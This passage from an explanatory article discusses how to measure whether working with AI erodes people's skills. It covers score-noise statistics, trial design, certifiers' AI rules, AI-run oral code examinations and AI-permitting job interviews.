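| 12 | Two new sets without AI, five near-transfer exercises, ten AI reports of which five contain planted errors, and a spoken explanation of two of her solutions |
| 13–16 | No web security practice |
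| 16 | The last two sets, without AI |

The friend marks the sets but withholds the answers until the end, so that Esme learns less from the test itself. To test debugging instead, the friend could plant one fault in each of 160 short programs and ask Esme to find it and explain why it causes the failure.

The schedule can show whether Esme has improved, but not whether the assistant helped or held her back. To get some evidence on that, she could toss a coin for each kind of flaw to decide whether to study it with the assistant or from documentation alone. The answer would be rough, because she would have only a handful of kinds to compare.

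### How much a score varies by chance

Esme's score will vary from probe to probe even if her skill stays the same. If she has a chance *p* of solving each of *n* problems, the standard error of her score, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20 problems and a 60% chance of solving each, the standard error of a probe score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two probe scores is √2 times as large, or about 15 points, because chance affects both scores.

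A fall from 12 correct answers to 9 is also 15 points. Even if Esme's skill had not changed, her score would fall by at least that much about one time in five, so a single drop is weak evidence that her skill is shrinking. By the usual standard of about two standard errors, her score would have to fall by about 30 points, or six problems, for luck to be an unlikely explanation. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula doesn't account for poor sleep or for one problem set being harder than another.

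Esme takes two sets at the most important points to reduce this noise. If she solves 14 of 40 problems at the start and 26 of 40 in week 12, she has gained 30 points with a standard error of about 11, which is hard to explain by luck. Beginners often improve that much, but an expert's skill may fade slowly. If Marta slipped from 80% to 70% on tests of 40 problems, the drop would be only about one standard error. She could get a better estimate by taking twelve monthly probes of 20 problems and fitting a line through all of them. At a success rate of around 60%, the standard error of the total change would be about 10 points, compared with 15 if she used only the first and last probes.

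### A trial with a comparison group

Researchers can detect smaller changes by averaging over many people. They could recruit security testers, give everyone the baseline tests, and randomly assign half to work with AI for six months and half to work without it. Random assignment makes keen or able people equally likely to end up in either group. Everyone would take the unassisted tests after three, six and seven months.

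The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, which means that four out of five such trials would detect a true difference of d. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the formula gives about 175 people per group. A loss of that size would move an average tester from the 50th percentile to about the 38th.

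| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.3 | about 175 |
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.75 | about 28 |

Shen and Tamkin had 26 people per group, enough for a good chance of detecting the large gap they found. A trial of that size would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about four times in five. If baseline scores have a correlation of 0.6 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed to detect that smaller difference from 175 per group to about 112.

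The follow-up has to last for months because learning and decay can both be slow, and some people will drop out in that time. If a fifth of them do, the researchers need to start with about 219 per group to finish with 175. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that drop-out can cause. If the participants with the lowest scores in the group without AI quit because the work is too hard, those who remain will look better and AI will seem more harmful than it is. The researchers should compare the baseline scores of those who left each group and still try to test them. They should also analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who secretly used AI.

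The group without AI is what separates decay from ordinary change:

effect of AI = (change in the AI group) − (change in the group without AI)

If the AI group's unassisted score falls by 8 points in six months and the other group's falls by 5, perhaps because the last set was harder, only 3 points of the AI group's drop could be due to the AI. If the AI group's score stays level while the other group gains 10 points, the AI users have lost no skill but have missed out on learning. The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group.

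A trial could let every tester use AI, but only on a randomly chosen half of the kinds of flaw they look for. This would be more practical than having half the testers work without AI for six months, which few employers would allow. Each tester would serve as their own comparison, although what they learned from the AI about one kind of flaw might help them with another.

### Reading the two trends together

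Unassisted scores are easier to interpret alongside the same people's results with AI. In this table, *dependence* means that people's results improve only while the AI is available.

| Results with AI | Results without AI | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Learning |
| Rise | No change | Dependence |
| Rise or no change | Fall | Decay, which the AI's help conceals |
| No change | Rise | Learning that assisted results don't reveal, perhaps because the AI already solves nearly everything |
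| No change | No change | No change in skill |
| Fall | No change | A worse tool, harder work or poorer use of the AI |
| Fall | Fall | Decay, or less effort on everything |

In a trial, a rise or fall should mean a change relative to the comparison group. A small test can also miss a change in skill. If Esme gets the same score on two probes of 20 problems, her real ability could still have moved by 20 points.

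### Security certificates

Certifiers already have to decide whether to let people use AI in exams. OffSec, which trains and certifies security testers, bans chatbots from its OSCP+ exam. The *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, updated August 2026) gives candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into a small network under supervision. They then have another day to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. The exam also bars tools that find and exploit flaws automatically, because it is meant to test the candidate's skill, not their ability to automate the work.

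OffSec compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person, as does CyberDefenders' *Exam rules and conduct*, though OffSec allows AI in one exam, the OSEE. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* allows AI if candidates disclose where, why and how they used it, but they must not use it to generate their answers or replace their own understanding. That rule is hard to enforce because a candidate could delegate the work and then have the AI write a convincing account of how they supervised it.

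These certifiers explain their rules but give no figures on how well successful candidates later do the job. A ban also works only if candidates obey it. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the accountancy body ACCA moved most of its exams back in person from March 2026 because AI had helped make remote supervision too difficult.

### Questions about submitted code

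Some universities let students use AI for their programming assignments and then question them about the result. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports the largest detailed recent test of this approach, with 247 students on an operating systems course. An AI examiner read each student's program and asked three questions about particular lines, adjusting the difficulty based on the previous answer. Students had 16 minutes to type their answers on a locked-down computer. A second AI graded the transcript without direct access to the program, and a third graded the program without seeing the transcript.

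One student's code showed strong signs of AI authorship, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another student could not explain a command that ends a loop in their own program and asked for a different question because they hadn't written that line. That student still scored 69, so the scoring seems generous.

On the two assignments with automatic tests, at least half the students got full marks, so the tests did little to distinguish between them. The examination scores varied much more. On the third assignment, they correlated with students' average grades across their degree (0.42) but hardly at all with the quality of the code (−0.07). This is reasonable evidence that the examination measures something about the student that can't be seen in the finished program.

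The correlation between examination scores and average grades is limited evidence that the examination measures programming skill, because grades also reflect diligence and general ability. Students who typed more also scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the correlation to 0.35. No human examiner marked the same students, and nobody tested whether high scorers could write a similar program without AI.

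One sitting is also a noisy measure. Students' scores on two assignments correlated at only 0.31. The AI grader was consistent when it re-marked the same transcript, so most of the variation must come from the questions, the answers or real differences in how well students understood the two programs. Human examiners may do no better. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams, and the two scores correlated at 0.34.

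The system also made mistakes. In 148 of 216 reviews of the third assignment, the AI took marks off for a fault in a file the teachers had supplied. All five appeals against examination scores succeeded.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an oral examination on a student's own program. The teacher first removes the comments, since AI-written code often comes with explanations that a student could read aloud. The teacher can also ask, "What did the AI decide that you didn't?" Students might prepare by having an AI coach them on their program. The paper argues that a student who practises until they can answer unpredictable questions has learned what the course intended. That is a good reply if the course aims at understanding, but someone can understand a program without being able to write one.

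Failing to explain a program doesn't prove that an AI wrote it. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study, from before ChatGPT, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code. Nerves could also lower a score, and *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) lists stress and examiner bias among the drawbacks of oral exams.

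### Job interviews

Employers have similar trouble. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) found that only 27% of hiring professionals were very or extremely confident they could tell AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skill. Some said it helped to ask candidates to explain their work, because an explanation was hard to fake. In *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, Jenney (2026) recalls interviews for an AI start-up in which candidates could use AI without limit. About 20% couldn't explain their solutions, including one whose working program began with a line he didn't understand.

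Meta now gives candidates one traditional coding interview without AI and one with it, according to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). In the second, they spend an hour fixing, extending and speeding up an existing program, and the assistant can answer questions but can't edit the files. Google is trying out an interview in which candidates read and debug code with its Gemini model, and interviewers judge how well they instruct the AI and check its output. TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews* quotes Meta's reasons for allowing AI, which are that the format resembles the job and makes cheating with AI less effective. Neither reason shows that interview scores predict how well people will work.

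Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, from Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of a test that allows AI. More than 1,000 applicants took the test, which involved making a program run faster on a simulated computer chip. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. Hume made the task harder, but Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

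Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and applicants would use AI in the job. Requiring applicants to beat Claude was no better, since they might spend half the time reading the problem while Claude was solving it. Hume replaced the task with odd puzzles that use a tiny set of instructions. These were harder for Claude but look less like the job.

Hume reports that scores on the new puzzles correlate well with the quality of applicants' past work, but gives no figure. The original test also seemed to work, since one applicant with an outstanding score soon solved a serious problem at the company. But an employer normally sees the later work of only the people it hires, so it can't tell how many good engineers it rejected because of the test.

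### Cost and relevance

Esme's schedule would take her about ten hours, plus her friend's time. For the group trial, the tests alone would take about 1,750 hours if 438 testers each took four one-hour tests. Employers would also lose whatever the AI would have added to the work of the group that didn't use it.

Oral examinations have become cheaper. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) identifies examiners' time and the need for a script to ensure consistency as their two recurring limits. The 628-student course took about 180 staff hours. The models in Sarne and colleagues' AI system cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, but a teaching assistant also spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 running it. People still have to check the results. Human audit is a core part of the procedure in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), where the audit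 rule flagged one of 37 examinations in one term.

A more fundamental objection is that unassisted tests measure an obsolete way of working. TCM Security argues that banning AI completely would disconnect its exams from real work, where AI is now a normal tool. This is a good argument against testing details that an agent now always handles.

But tests with AI go out of date as well. Hume needed three versions of one test in about two years because each new model changed what a good score meant. An unassisted score doesn't depend on the latest model, so researchers can compare it over several years. The objection is also weaker for someone like Marta, who has to check an AI's work.

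Unassisted tests don't have to recreate past working conditions. GIAC, another security certifier, lets candidates bring printed books and notes to its exams. Marta's probe could allow documentation and ordinary software. It could leave out details she no longer needs and ask where she would look for flaws in an unfamiliar website. It could then give her an agent's report that the site is safe and ask whether she would sign it.
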